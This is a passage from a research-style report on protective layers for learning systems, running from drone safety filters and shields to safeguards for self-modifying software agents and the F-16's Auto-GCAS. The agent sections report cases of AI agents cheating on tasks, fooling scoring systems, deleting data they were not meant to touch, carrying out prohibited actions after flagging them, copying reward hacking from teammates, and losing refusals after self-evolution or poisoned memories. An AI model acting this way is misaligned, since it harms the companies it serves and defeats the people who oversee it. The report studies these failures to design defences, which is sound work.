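The planner still controls everything else, such as movement along the line, and the drone slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. A larger γ would let it fly faster for longer before braking.

The guarantee holds while the controller is still learning, because the filter checks each action however the controller chose it. But Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system is an open problem. The calculation that corrects the action can take too long on some systems, and sometimes no action satisfies the condition. For example, if gusts limited the drone's braking to 3 m/s², the filter would require more than that whenever the drone was closer than 10 metres at 8 m/s. Filters can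 also chatter, when small fluctuations near the edge turn the correction on and off rapidly. This makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

### Shields

Barrier functions suit limits on continuous quantities such as distance, while a shield enforces rules about sequences of events, like the temporal-logic rules in the previous section. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of situations and list the actions available in each. A program finds the situations from which the shield can enforce the rule indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those situations, or replaces it with a permitted one.

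The shield can enforce some rules without planning ahead. To ensure that the drone verifies a command before executing it, the shield only has to record which commands have passed verification. Other rules require it to look ahead, such as the rule that the battery must never run out away from base. Suppose the drone is three segments from base with enough charge for six. The shield allows it to fly one segment further out, because it would then have charge for five segments and need four to return. The shield blocks the next segment out, which would leave charge for four with five needed, even though the drone has used only one of its six segments of charge.

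If headwinds can double the charge that a segment uses, returning from the first position may take all six units, so the drone has to turn back immediately. A shield whose model left out headwinds would have let it fly on. As with Simplex, the guarantee holds only for the events that the model includes.

Shields can work from the start of training, when a learning system tries actions almost at random, but they can also leave the system badly trained. If the shield replaces every dangerous action and training does not penalise the attempt, the planner may keep proposing such actions because they never have bad consequences. It would then look safe in every test but be dangerous without the shield. The drone company should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and treat the shield as a permanent part of the system.

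### Constrained reinforcement learning

Engineers can also build limits into the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for undesirable events and a budget for that cost:

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ B

A common method replaces this with a single score to maximise:

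reward − λ × (cost − B)

The training program raises λ when the cost is over budget, so that undesirable events count for more, and lowers it when the cost is under budget. Unlike the fixed penalty in the previous section, this method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance how large the penalty should be.

The budget still limits only the average rate of breaches. Suppose the company allows one breach of the distance limit per 1,000 segments. If all the breaches happened in gusts, which affect a third of segments, the planner could breach the limit three times per 1,000 segments in gusts and stay within budget. The planner also has to breach the limit during training to learn what causes breaches, so early training should take place in a simulator. Even after training, the planner keeps to the budget only approximately, and only in conditions like those in training.

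This makes constrained learning unsuitable as the only protection for a hard limit. It works better for quantities the company is willing to trade off, such as noise or battery wear. It can also teach a planner to stay away from the limit, so the protective layer intervenes less often.

| Method | What it guarantees | During learning? | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The system stays where the fallback can recover it | Yes | A correct recoverable region, working sensors, switching in time |
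| Safety filter | The system stays in the safe set | Yes | A valid barrier function, enough control power, a fast enough calculation |
| Shield | The system never breaks the rule | Yes | A model that includes everything that can happen |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average cost stays near or below a budget | No, only after successful training | Conditions in service that resemble those in training |

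The first three methods all keep the system in a set of states from which a safe action is always available. Auto-GCAS applies the same idea to aircraft flying towards the ground. Engineers can combine the methods, for example by using a filter for small corrections and a fallback for serious problems.

### Blind sensors and excessive caution

A protective layer cannot respond to hazards missing from its data. The inspection drone calculates its distance from the line with a map, so its monitor cannot account for a conductor installed since the map was made. The rover's monitor ignored anything higher than the rover's own height of half a metre and reduced the rest to distances in three directions.

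Bansal and colleagues worked with a lidar detector that is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to detect an obstacle 20 metres away if it is at least half a metre tall. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which a car could still stop for an obstacle of a given size. The guarantee assumes that the lidar itself is working and that obstacles do not move towards the car.

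The detector can detect an obstacle but cannot determine whether it is in the car's lane. In an earlier design, the safety layer therefore made emergency stops for some obstacles that the car would have passed safely. The driving network had information about where the lanes were, but safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use information from a component that nobody can verify.

Bansal and colleagues used a diagram of the dependencies between functions to work out when an exception is acceptable. They showed that the safety layer may use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. If the network misses an obstacle but identifies the lanes correctly, the original guarantee still holds. They rejected using any function that feeds into the network's obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and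 its backup.

They tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design. An injected fault made the driving network miss a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 runs |
| Earlier safety layer | Stopped safely in all 10 runs | Finished 1 run, no collisions |
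| Safety layer that uses lane detection | Stopped safely in all 10 runs | Finished 7 runs, no collisions |

Using the lanes removed most of the unnecessary stops without causing a collision. A separate experiment tested communication in the other direction. Before braking, the safety layer sent a planner the obstacle's location and allowed time for it to choose a new route. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, but success depended on the planner changing lanes early enough.

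The drawback is that the new safety layer carries more risk than the earlier one when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. As an illustration, if each fault had a 50% chance of spreading to whatever depends on it, the chance of a system failure when both functions fail would be 75% for the network alone, 50% with the earlier safety layer and 62.5% with the new one. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither safety layer guarantees anything once lane detection fails.

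That is reasonable if joint failures are rare, but the diagram cannot show whether they are. In the system tested, one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensors. Neither output depends on the other, but fog or a bad update could spoil both. An integrator copying the design should measure how often the two fail together, especially in poor conditions, because the simulator had only clear weather, daylight and no other traffic.

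### Systems with foundation models

Robots and vehicles increasingly include foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for such systems. It contains no new experiments but describes how researchers expect to extend the older methods.

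They don't expect anyone to verify a large general-purpose model soon, and they argue that one can be used without being verified first. In their proposal, the model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but its suggestions reach the motors only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation still hold. A shield handles individual bad actions, and a verified fallback takes over if the assumptions behind the system fail. If engineers replace the model, they may have to recheck only the parts of the safety argument that the new model affects.

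Foundation models make safety limits harder to monitor. A drone's distance from a line is a number that a monitor can compare with a limit. A foundation model may instead describe the scene as a list of objects and their relationships, which the monitor then checks. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the description leaves out a pedestrian, every later step can be logically correct and still be wrong about the world. They want each item in the description to include its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, so that the monitor can restrict the system when the evidence is weak.

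That would help only when the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well, and a model that overlooks a pedestrian may report no uncertainty. Engineers can set the thresholds by testing, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee. For hard limits, it is safer to give the monitor a separate, simpler sensor. Nesti and colleagues, for example, let the rover's network use a camera but based the monitor on lidar alone.

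## Keeping self-modifying software agents within security and policy limits

A software agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by using tools, for example to read files, run commands or send messages. Many agents also adapt by saving notes on past tasks or writing new tools for themselves. The drone company might use such an agent to manage the computers that store its flight records.

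The methods that keep a drone within its limits transfer only partly to a self-modifying software agent. A drone moves continuously, so a monitor can detect it approaching a limit and make it brake harder. An agent's actions, such as deleting a database, are discrete, so there is no shrinking distance to serve as a warning.

An action's meaning also depends on its context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a database's storage less than 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95% that contains a folder called "active". The agent assumes the folder holds backups still in progress and decides to empty it, but the folder actually holds the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, and the same command would be routine in a folder of outdated backups.

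An agent may also have no safe state to return to. A drone can hover, but stopping an agent does not restore deleted files or recall an e-mail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 17.1% of the incidents as hard to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and people probably post more about dramatic failures, so these percentages are a poor guide to how common such harm is.

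Shields handle discrete actions, but they need a model of what every action can lead to, which is impractical for an agent that can run almost any command. Keeping the check outside the component that adapts is the part of the earlier approach that still applies.

### What an agent can change about itself

| Part | Typical change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent saves a summary of a finished task | A habit that worked once spreads to cases where it does harm |
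| Instructions | The agent turns a note into a standing rule | An outsider's remark gains the authority of company policy |
| Tools | The agent writes a program or installs one from the internet | Flawed or malicious code runs with the agent's permissions |
| Workflow | The agent reorders its steps or combines several answers | The new order drops a check or favours unsafe answers |
| Weights | The agent trains its model on its own output | The model stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can read the change |

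The risk to instructions is easy to miss because the information can be accurate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes a test in which agents receive the same statement from different sources, only one of which is allowed to authorise a later action. When an agent condenses its notes, it can lose track of the source and then treat both versions alike. For example, "invoices under £500 need no approval" might be the finance director's decision or a claim in a supplier's e-mail.

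Agents usually keep a change because it helped them finish a task. Chen and colleagues point out that this success is evidence that the change is useful, but it doesn't give the agent permission to use the change elsewhere.

### Evidence that safety declines

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named self-improvement that leads to harmful results "misevolution". They tested changes to memory, tools, workflow and weights separately.

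In the memory test, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. In the workflow test, a search program spent 20 rounds rearranging another agent's steps to improve the agent's score on ordinary programming tasks. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code.

| What adapted | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests fulfilled, before and after |
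|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4%, then 54.4% | 0.6%, then 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3%, then 5.6% | 54.4%, then 83.1% |

The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous if the request was harmful.

Another memory test used 40 cases in which an action had earned good ratings in the past but did not suit the present request. Seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Such behavior can appear suddenly. In one simulation with ten test questions, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed. This single result suggests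 that an agent can pass a test at round 50 and fail the same test ten rounds later.

Agents acted unsafely both with tools they wrote and with tools they found. Eight models created a tool for one task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time to turn the code into a tool.

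Every tested model became less safe when trained on its own output, even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be safer to begin with. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, made a stronger case that the memories themselves cause the decline. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, and the models' weights never changed. Across seven models and three sets of harmful tasks, the agents carried out more of the tasks after gathering experience in all 21 comparisons. On harmful browser tasks, for example, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

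To rule out the effect of longer prompts, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions. Retrieving more memories at once made safety worse, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience.

Their explanation is that memories of successful work show an agent how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. This does not explain every case, since between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases in the household tasks arose mainly because the memories helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had become better at a harmful task it had previously failed at, rather than more willing to attempt it. The harm to the company is the same, but an agent that seems safe because it is incompetent will become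 more dangerous as it improves.

Storing examples of refusals reduced the harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A company that tries this remedy has to measure both effects.

Agents that share a work record can learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A company should therefore keep rejected work where engineers can read it and other agents can't.

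### Why instructions are not enough

The company could tell the agent what its limits are, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating included fooling the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using.

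The estimates for individual models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, so replacing one model with another can change how often an agent breaks its limits even if its instructions stay the same. Low rates also add up. At 0.8%, an agent doing 1,000 such tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day.

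Some of this behaviour is not due to misunderstanding. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

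Better instructions reduced unsafe behavior but did not eliminate it. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still well above the 0.6% it fulfilled before it had any memories. Telling agents to check outside code for safety raised the most careful model's refusal rate for malicious samples from 7.3% to 69%, so it still accepted nearly a third of them.

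### One proposed change, five checks

Suppose the drone company's agent proposes to empty the "active" backup folder, as in He and Yu's scenario, and to save the procedure as a tool for next time. The company has five chances to prevent or limit the harm.

1. **Least privilege.** The agent has only the permissions its job requires. It can read storage figures and propose deletions, but it cannot delete backups itself or change its own rules and permissions. Removing old backups is part of its job, so a broad permission to propose deletions would let this one through. A narrower permission, covering only files more than 30 days old in the "historical" folder, would stop it.
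2. **Rule check.** Before any action runs, an ordinary program compares it with written rules. A good rule here would require that at least one backup that engineers have successfully restored in a test must remain. A badly written one would miss the problem. He and Yu's sample rules include a condition called "active-restores-exist", but it counts storage volumes. Emptying a folder leaves the volume in place, so the condition would still hold and the proposal would go ahead.
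3. **Approval.** An irreversible change goes to a person. The request should state the effect, such as "deletes all three restore points, none remain", and a program should take those facts from the storage system. The agent's own summary might be "removes old backups". This step works only if people read what they approve.
4. **Reversible execution.** If the person approves the change anyway, a separate program moves the files to cheaper storage for 30 days before erasing them. The disk has its space back and engineers can still undo the mistake. Payments and e-mails often can't be undone, so they need stricter approval or a delay before they take effect.
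5. **Log.** A separate system records the proposal, the evidence the agent used, the results of the rule check, the approver's name and the outcome. The agent cannot edit or delete these entries. Engineers can use them to find and restore the files.

The new tool is a change to the agent and should go through the same steps. The agent may draft the tool but not activate it. A program scans the draft, an engineer approves it, the company keeps the previous version, and the log links the tool to the task it came from. If the company checked only the deletion, the agent could keep the faulty procedure and propose it again. Shao and colleagues also recommend rechecking a tool whenever the agent uses it in a new setting, though they have not tested this.

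### How much rule checks block

Writing rules for every tool by hand is slow, so several systems automatically translate a company's written policy into checks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes one that decides in microseconds without calling a language model. It accepts facts only from users and actual tool results, never from the agent's own claims. But the translation can go wrong. The policy "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two authentication tools, so no conversation could get past the first step.

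Checks that examine one action at a time can also miss harmful sequences. An agent may have permission to read customer files and to send e-mail, but not to e-mail strangers after reading the files. *VIGIL* (2026) identifies this weakness in an earlier system, AgentSpec, which applies its rules to each pending action without access to evidence elsewhere in the record.

Such checks can disrupt a lot of legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded agent runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks in one benchmark and 72% of attack sequences in another, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were attacks, the rules would catch about 7 of them and flag about 290 harmless runs, so only about one alert in 42 would be genuine.

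*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found cases in which checks that block actions raised the share of tasks agents completed, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the tasks impossible to finish.

Anyone comparing suppliers' figures needs to know how they were counted. Some systems can ask the user for clarification as well as allow or block an action. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts a request for clarification as a miss if the action would have broken a policy and as a false alarm if it would not. A supplier that counted these requests as successes would report better rates for the same system. The figures also depend on which legitimate work is included in the test. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a tougher test that includes permitted actions close to the boundary and harmless ones that resemble violations.

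### Collective certification

Fixed rules catch only dangers that someone has described. In June 2026, He and Yu proposed also requiring a panel of AI reviewers to certify each infrastructure change before it takes effect.

The agent submits its proposed change with a signed record of the evidence behind it. The system then calculates a consequence score, R, between 0 and 1:

R_base = max(B × P, γ × I, λ × S)

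R = 1 − (1 − R_base) × (1 − η × U)

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege required, I how irreversible the change is, S how sensitive the data are, and U how incomplete the evidence is. The company sets γ, λ and η. Taking the largest term prevents an average from hiding a serious danger.

For the backup folder, suppose the three terms are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.4, with the 0.9 due to irreversibility. R_base is then 0.9. If η × U is 0.3, the missing evidence raises the score to 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93.

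A higher score means a larger panel, a stricter approval threshold and reviewers whose past errors overlap less. In the tests, panels had two, four or seven members, which used different models and had different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each reviewer works in isolation, with no network access and no power to change anything, and returns a signed vote. The system weights each approval by the reviewer's record and confidence, and the total must reach the threshold. Reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. Before carrying out a change, a separate gate confirms that the right panel voted on exactly that change.

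He and Yu tested the system on invented changes to cloud services, databases and access permissions. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each tested five times.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One AI reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

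The mixed panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 attempts and typically took 1.5 to 4.1 seconds to decide. The single-model panel was no better than one AI checking its own work, so the benefit came more from the differences between reviewers than from their number.

The assurance is still only probabilistic. He and Yu can prove that no change takes effect without valid votes from the correct panel, provided the gate works as designed and its keys are secure, but they cannot prove that the panel's decision is right. If four reviewers each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe changes and all four must agree, the panel will approve about 0.1% of unsafe changes when their errors are independent and 18.5% when their errors are identical. In He and Yu's simulation, the mixed panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% to 8.4% as the reviewers' errors became more similar.

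Nobody can know in advance how far the reviewers' mistakes will overlap on a new kind of change. He and Yu estimated the overlap from past cases, and such estimates go out of date when a supplier updates a model. Their test changes also came from templates, and the main results exclude cases with too little evidence for a clear verdict, though real agents will encounter such cases.

About a third of the changes in the test were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, the panel would reject about 10 unsafe and 31 safe changes in every 1,000, so about three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken. A panel is therefore better suited to changes that fixed rules can't settle, and its approval should never override a hard limit.

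### Poisoned data and updates

An adaptive agent is also exposed to poisoned data, information that somebody has planted so that the agent will learn something harmful. The company can treat this as a security limit of the same form as its rule for training data:

¬activate(x) W authorised(x)

An agent must not let a saved note, instruction, tool or model update influence any action until the right person has authorised that use. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to act on it. For example, an agent may be allowed to keep a supplier's e-mail and quote from it, but not to follow instructions in it. To enforce the rule, the company has to attach the source and permitted uses to each item when the agent saves it, and a program has to check them when the agent retrieves it.

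Deleting poisoned data may not remove its effects, because an agent may already have summarised a bad record in its memory and built a tool from the summary. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of attacks that worked through such learned skills survived the deletion of the original records. Engineers therefore need to use the log to find everything the agent derived from the bad source, disable it, and return to a version from before the source entered the system.

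They also need to inspect what the agent has stored, because harmful material can stay dormant until a later task leads the agent to retrieve it. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, all 21 self-improving set-ups wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. Checking only for harm in the new session would have missed the unsafe skills in the other six.

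Weights are the hardest part to clean because engineers cannot find and remove a single bad record from a trained model. The safest remedy is to restore the last weights saved before the bad data arrived and retrain without that data. The company can do this only if it has kept those weights and knows when the data arrived.

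## Deciding when the protective layer intervenes and who can override it

Operators may switch off a protective layer if it interrupts them too often, and they may take risks it can't protect against if they depend on it too much. The best-documented example is a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft from its pilot.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when a pilot is distracted, loses track of which way is up, or passes out in a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

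Engineers had tried warnings first. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2005–06 defence department study that found fighters were still hitting the ground at the same rate despite numerous warning systems. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and pilots tend to turn off warnings that sound too often. Civil pilots do this too. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don’t Mute TAWS Alerts* describes several fatal crashes in which the terrain warnings were off, including one in Alaska in 2015 that killed all nine people on a sightseeing flight.

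Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. It contains no learned part, but its designers had to settle a question that applies to any protective layer, which is how early it may intervene. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give its three design principles in order of priority:

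1. **Do no harm.** The system must not harm the pilot or the aircraft.
2. **Do not impede.** It must not interfere with the mission.
3. **Avoid collision.** It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Collision avoidance comes last among the design priorities for Auto-GCAS, even though the system was built for that purpose. Pilots can switch it off, so a version that prevented slightly more crashes in tests but disrupted normal flying might save fewer people in service if pilots turned it off.

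### The nuisance budget

The designers needed to know when pilots would consider an intervention too early. In flight tests that began in 1997 with Swedish support, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the testers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

Niedober and colleagues report that an intervention is a nuisance if it starts more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground, and too late if it starts after that moment. The designers call this interval the nuisance budget. Time to the last possible recovery accounts for whether the aircraft is flying level or diving, unlike height above the ground, which previous designs used. A height of 500 feet is ample in level flight but far too little in a steep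 dive.

The terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted recovery are all slightly wrong, so the system pulls up earlier to compensate. This extra margin also has to fit within the 1.5-second limit, so using a less accurate sensor means accepting either nuisance interventions or less protection.

An airliner cannot pull up as hard as a fighter, but it usually has a conscious crew with more time to respond. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes an automatic recovery system for airliners that would sound its usual warnings and then wait at least six to nine seconds after the "Pull up" warning before taking over.

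The drone company could set its own nuisance budget in a simulator. Operators would fly by hand towards a power line and brake when they felt uncomfortable. Suppose they usually brake one second before the last possible moment. At the top speed of 8 m/s, a monitor always set for the weaker braking found in gusts intervenes 14.7 metres from the boundary. In calm air the drone needs only 10 metres to stop, so the monitor intervenes 4.7 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, early. Most operators would probably accept that, because they would usually have braked by then.

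### Why pilots accepted it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about Auto-GCAS and interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because it was reliable in tests and recovered the aircraft the way pilots are trained to. They also liked a cue on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. Two arrowheads move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point at which the system will act, so an intervention does not surprise the pilot.

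The engineers behind Auto-GCAS understood what pilots wanted. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of these engineers how much automation they would accept in the system, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 80% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. In an earlier part of the project, 65% of pilots had also chosen level 7.

Test pilots know a system unusually well, so their trust may not be typical. Only about 12% of the 142 operational Air Force pilots who answered an online survey had experienced an activation, so most had to base their trust on training, reputation and other pilots' stories. An analysis of survey answers from operational F-16 pilots found that those who thought the system more useful also used it more.

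For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. They judged that the pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. The pilots were sceptical at first but gained trust as the system saved lives. The pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware, which may have protected the software's reputation. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), an Air Force safety engineer recalls that pilots went from saying "I don't like the computer flying my airplane" to talking about friends the system might have saved.

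This research supports the design, but it consists of what pilots said about the system, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that developed it. None of it compares Auto-GCAS with a version that intervenes earlier, so it cannot show how much the nuisance budget contributed to pilots' acceptance.

### How many people it has saved

Official counts of people saved by the system range from 12 to 15. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The highest count, also the most recent dated one, is from November 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety told Cremedas that 15 people were alive because of the system.

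The counts differ partly because people disagree about what qualifies as a save. The F-22 fighter has a simpler version of the system, which enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* describes a 2016 flight over the Gulf of Mexico in which a disoriented F-22 pilot heard the system's alert and recovered without further help. The Safety Center counts this as one of three F-22 saves, because the pilot would probably have hit the water or gone below the minimum altitude without the alert. Lockheed Martin counts only a 2020 flight in Alaska, when the software took control of an inverted, diving aircraft. Counting any save requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is much easier when the pilot was unconscious.

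Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

A similar system might prevent about a quarter of fatal accidents in general aviation, which is largely private and training flights in small aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version that NASA designed with small aircraft in mind. It prevented 98.45% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated flights towards terrain. This is close to the 98% that Auto-GCAS was designed to achieve, although the two figures come from different kinds of test.

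The researchers then replayed 8,241 recorded flights by Cessna 172s near Van Nuys airport in California to see when the system would have intervened. It would have intervened unnecessarily on 34.05% of them. In the replays, it activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours of flying, or about twice an hour. Some of these activations were reasonable responses to pilots practising emergency landings, and a few came from errors in the recorded data, so the true nuisance rate is somewhat lower. But most occurred near runways, where an unexpected climb or turn could itself be dangerous.

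The system already ignored terrain on known runways, which had cut the share of flights with activations from about 60% to 34% in one month of flights. Many of the remaining activations came just before the runway, as pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. Hook and colleagues suggest widening the zone in which the system does not activate. However, most crashes into terrain happen on approach or landing, according to Plane & Pilot, so a wider zone could remove protection where pilots often need it.

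The protection rate alone would not have revealed this problem. An integrator choosing a protective layer should also ask how often it intervenes unnecessarily during ordinary work, as measured on recordings of that work.

### Why most interventions can be false

As with alerts about software agents, most interventions by an accurate monitor can be false when danger is rare. Suppose one drone segment in 1,000 is unsafe, meaning that it would break the distance limit. The monitor catches 99% of unsafe segments and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. For every 1,000 segments, the expected numbers are:

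| | Monitor intervenes | Monitor does not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe segments | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Safe segments | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |
| Total | 20.97 | 979.03 | 1,000 |

Only 0.99 of the 20.97 interventions, or about 5%, are genuine. Catching every unsafe segment would barely change this share, since there is only one to catch. Reducing the share of safe segments flagged from 2% to 0.1% would raise the share of genuine interventions to 50%. If one segment in 100 were unsafe, a third of the original monitor's interventions would be genuine.

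An operator who flies 50 segments a shift would see about one false intervention per shift and one genuine intervention a month. The monitor would miss an unsafe segment once in 100,000 segments, or once in 2,000 shifts. The operator would therefore learn almost nothing about the monitor's misses, despite learning a great deal about its false alarms.

### How false alarms and misses affect operators

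False alarms mainly affect how operators respond when a system intervenes. Operators react more slowly, dismiss the alert or turn the system off. After misses, the main change is in what operators do when there is no alert. They can no longer assume that no alert means no danger, so they start checking for themselves, which takes effort but is sensible when a monitor misses things.

The drone's monitor is much more reliable when it is silent than when it intervenes. The chance that a segment is unsafe is about 1 in 98,000 when the monitor is silent and about 1 in 21 when it intervenes. The chance after an intervention is still nearly 50 times higher than for an average segment, so the operator should take every intervention seriously even though most are false. Operators who judge the monitor only by how often it is right will find this hard to accept.

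If operators can override the monitor, this distrust can make the system less safe. Suppose an operator can cancel any intervention and, after months of false ones, cancels 90% of all interventions without looking at the reason. The monitor still detects 99% of unsafe segments but stops only about 10% of them.

Telling operators to be patient is unlikely to prevent this. The company can reduce false interventions by using better sensors, or by basing the braking distance on the wind at the drone. The screen should also show a reason for each intervention that the operator can check quickly, such as "11.8 metres from the boundary, closing at 8 m/s".

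### Whether protection invites more risk

People who feel protected may take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed Auto-GCAS would always save them, or even use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this easier because they show pilots how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery. Auto-GCAS's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they did before it was installed.

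Some evidence supports this concern. Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that the cue could change how pilots flew on operations. But their study relied on interviews, as did much of the work with test pilots, and neither measured whether pilots flew lower or dived more steeply after getting the system. The evidence shows that risk compensation is possible, but not how common or serious it is.

How much extra risk would cancel the layer's benefit depends mainly on what the layer cannot detect. If the drone's monitor stops 99% of unsafe segments, operators would have to accept 100 times as many unsafe segments before breaches returned to their original level. If 10% of unsafe segments instead involve conductors missing from the map, which the monitor never detects, and it stops 99% of the rest, it stops only 89% overall, and about nine times as many unsafe segments would cancel its benefit.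 The danger would be greatest when operators rely on the monitor to fly close to lines in an area with an outdated map.

The company can check for risk compensation by recording how close operators fly to the limit, and how often the monitor intervenes, before and after the company installs the layer or changes its display. If operators fly closer to the limit while the planner, weather and routes stay similar, they may be treating it as a target.

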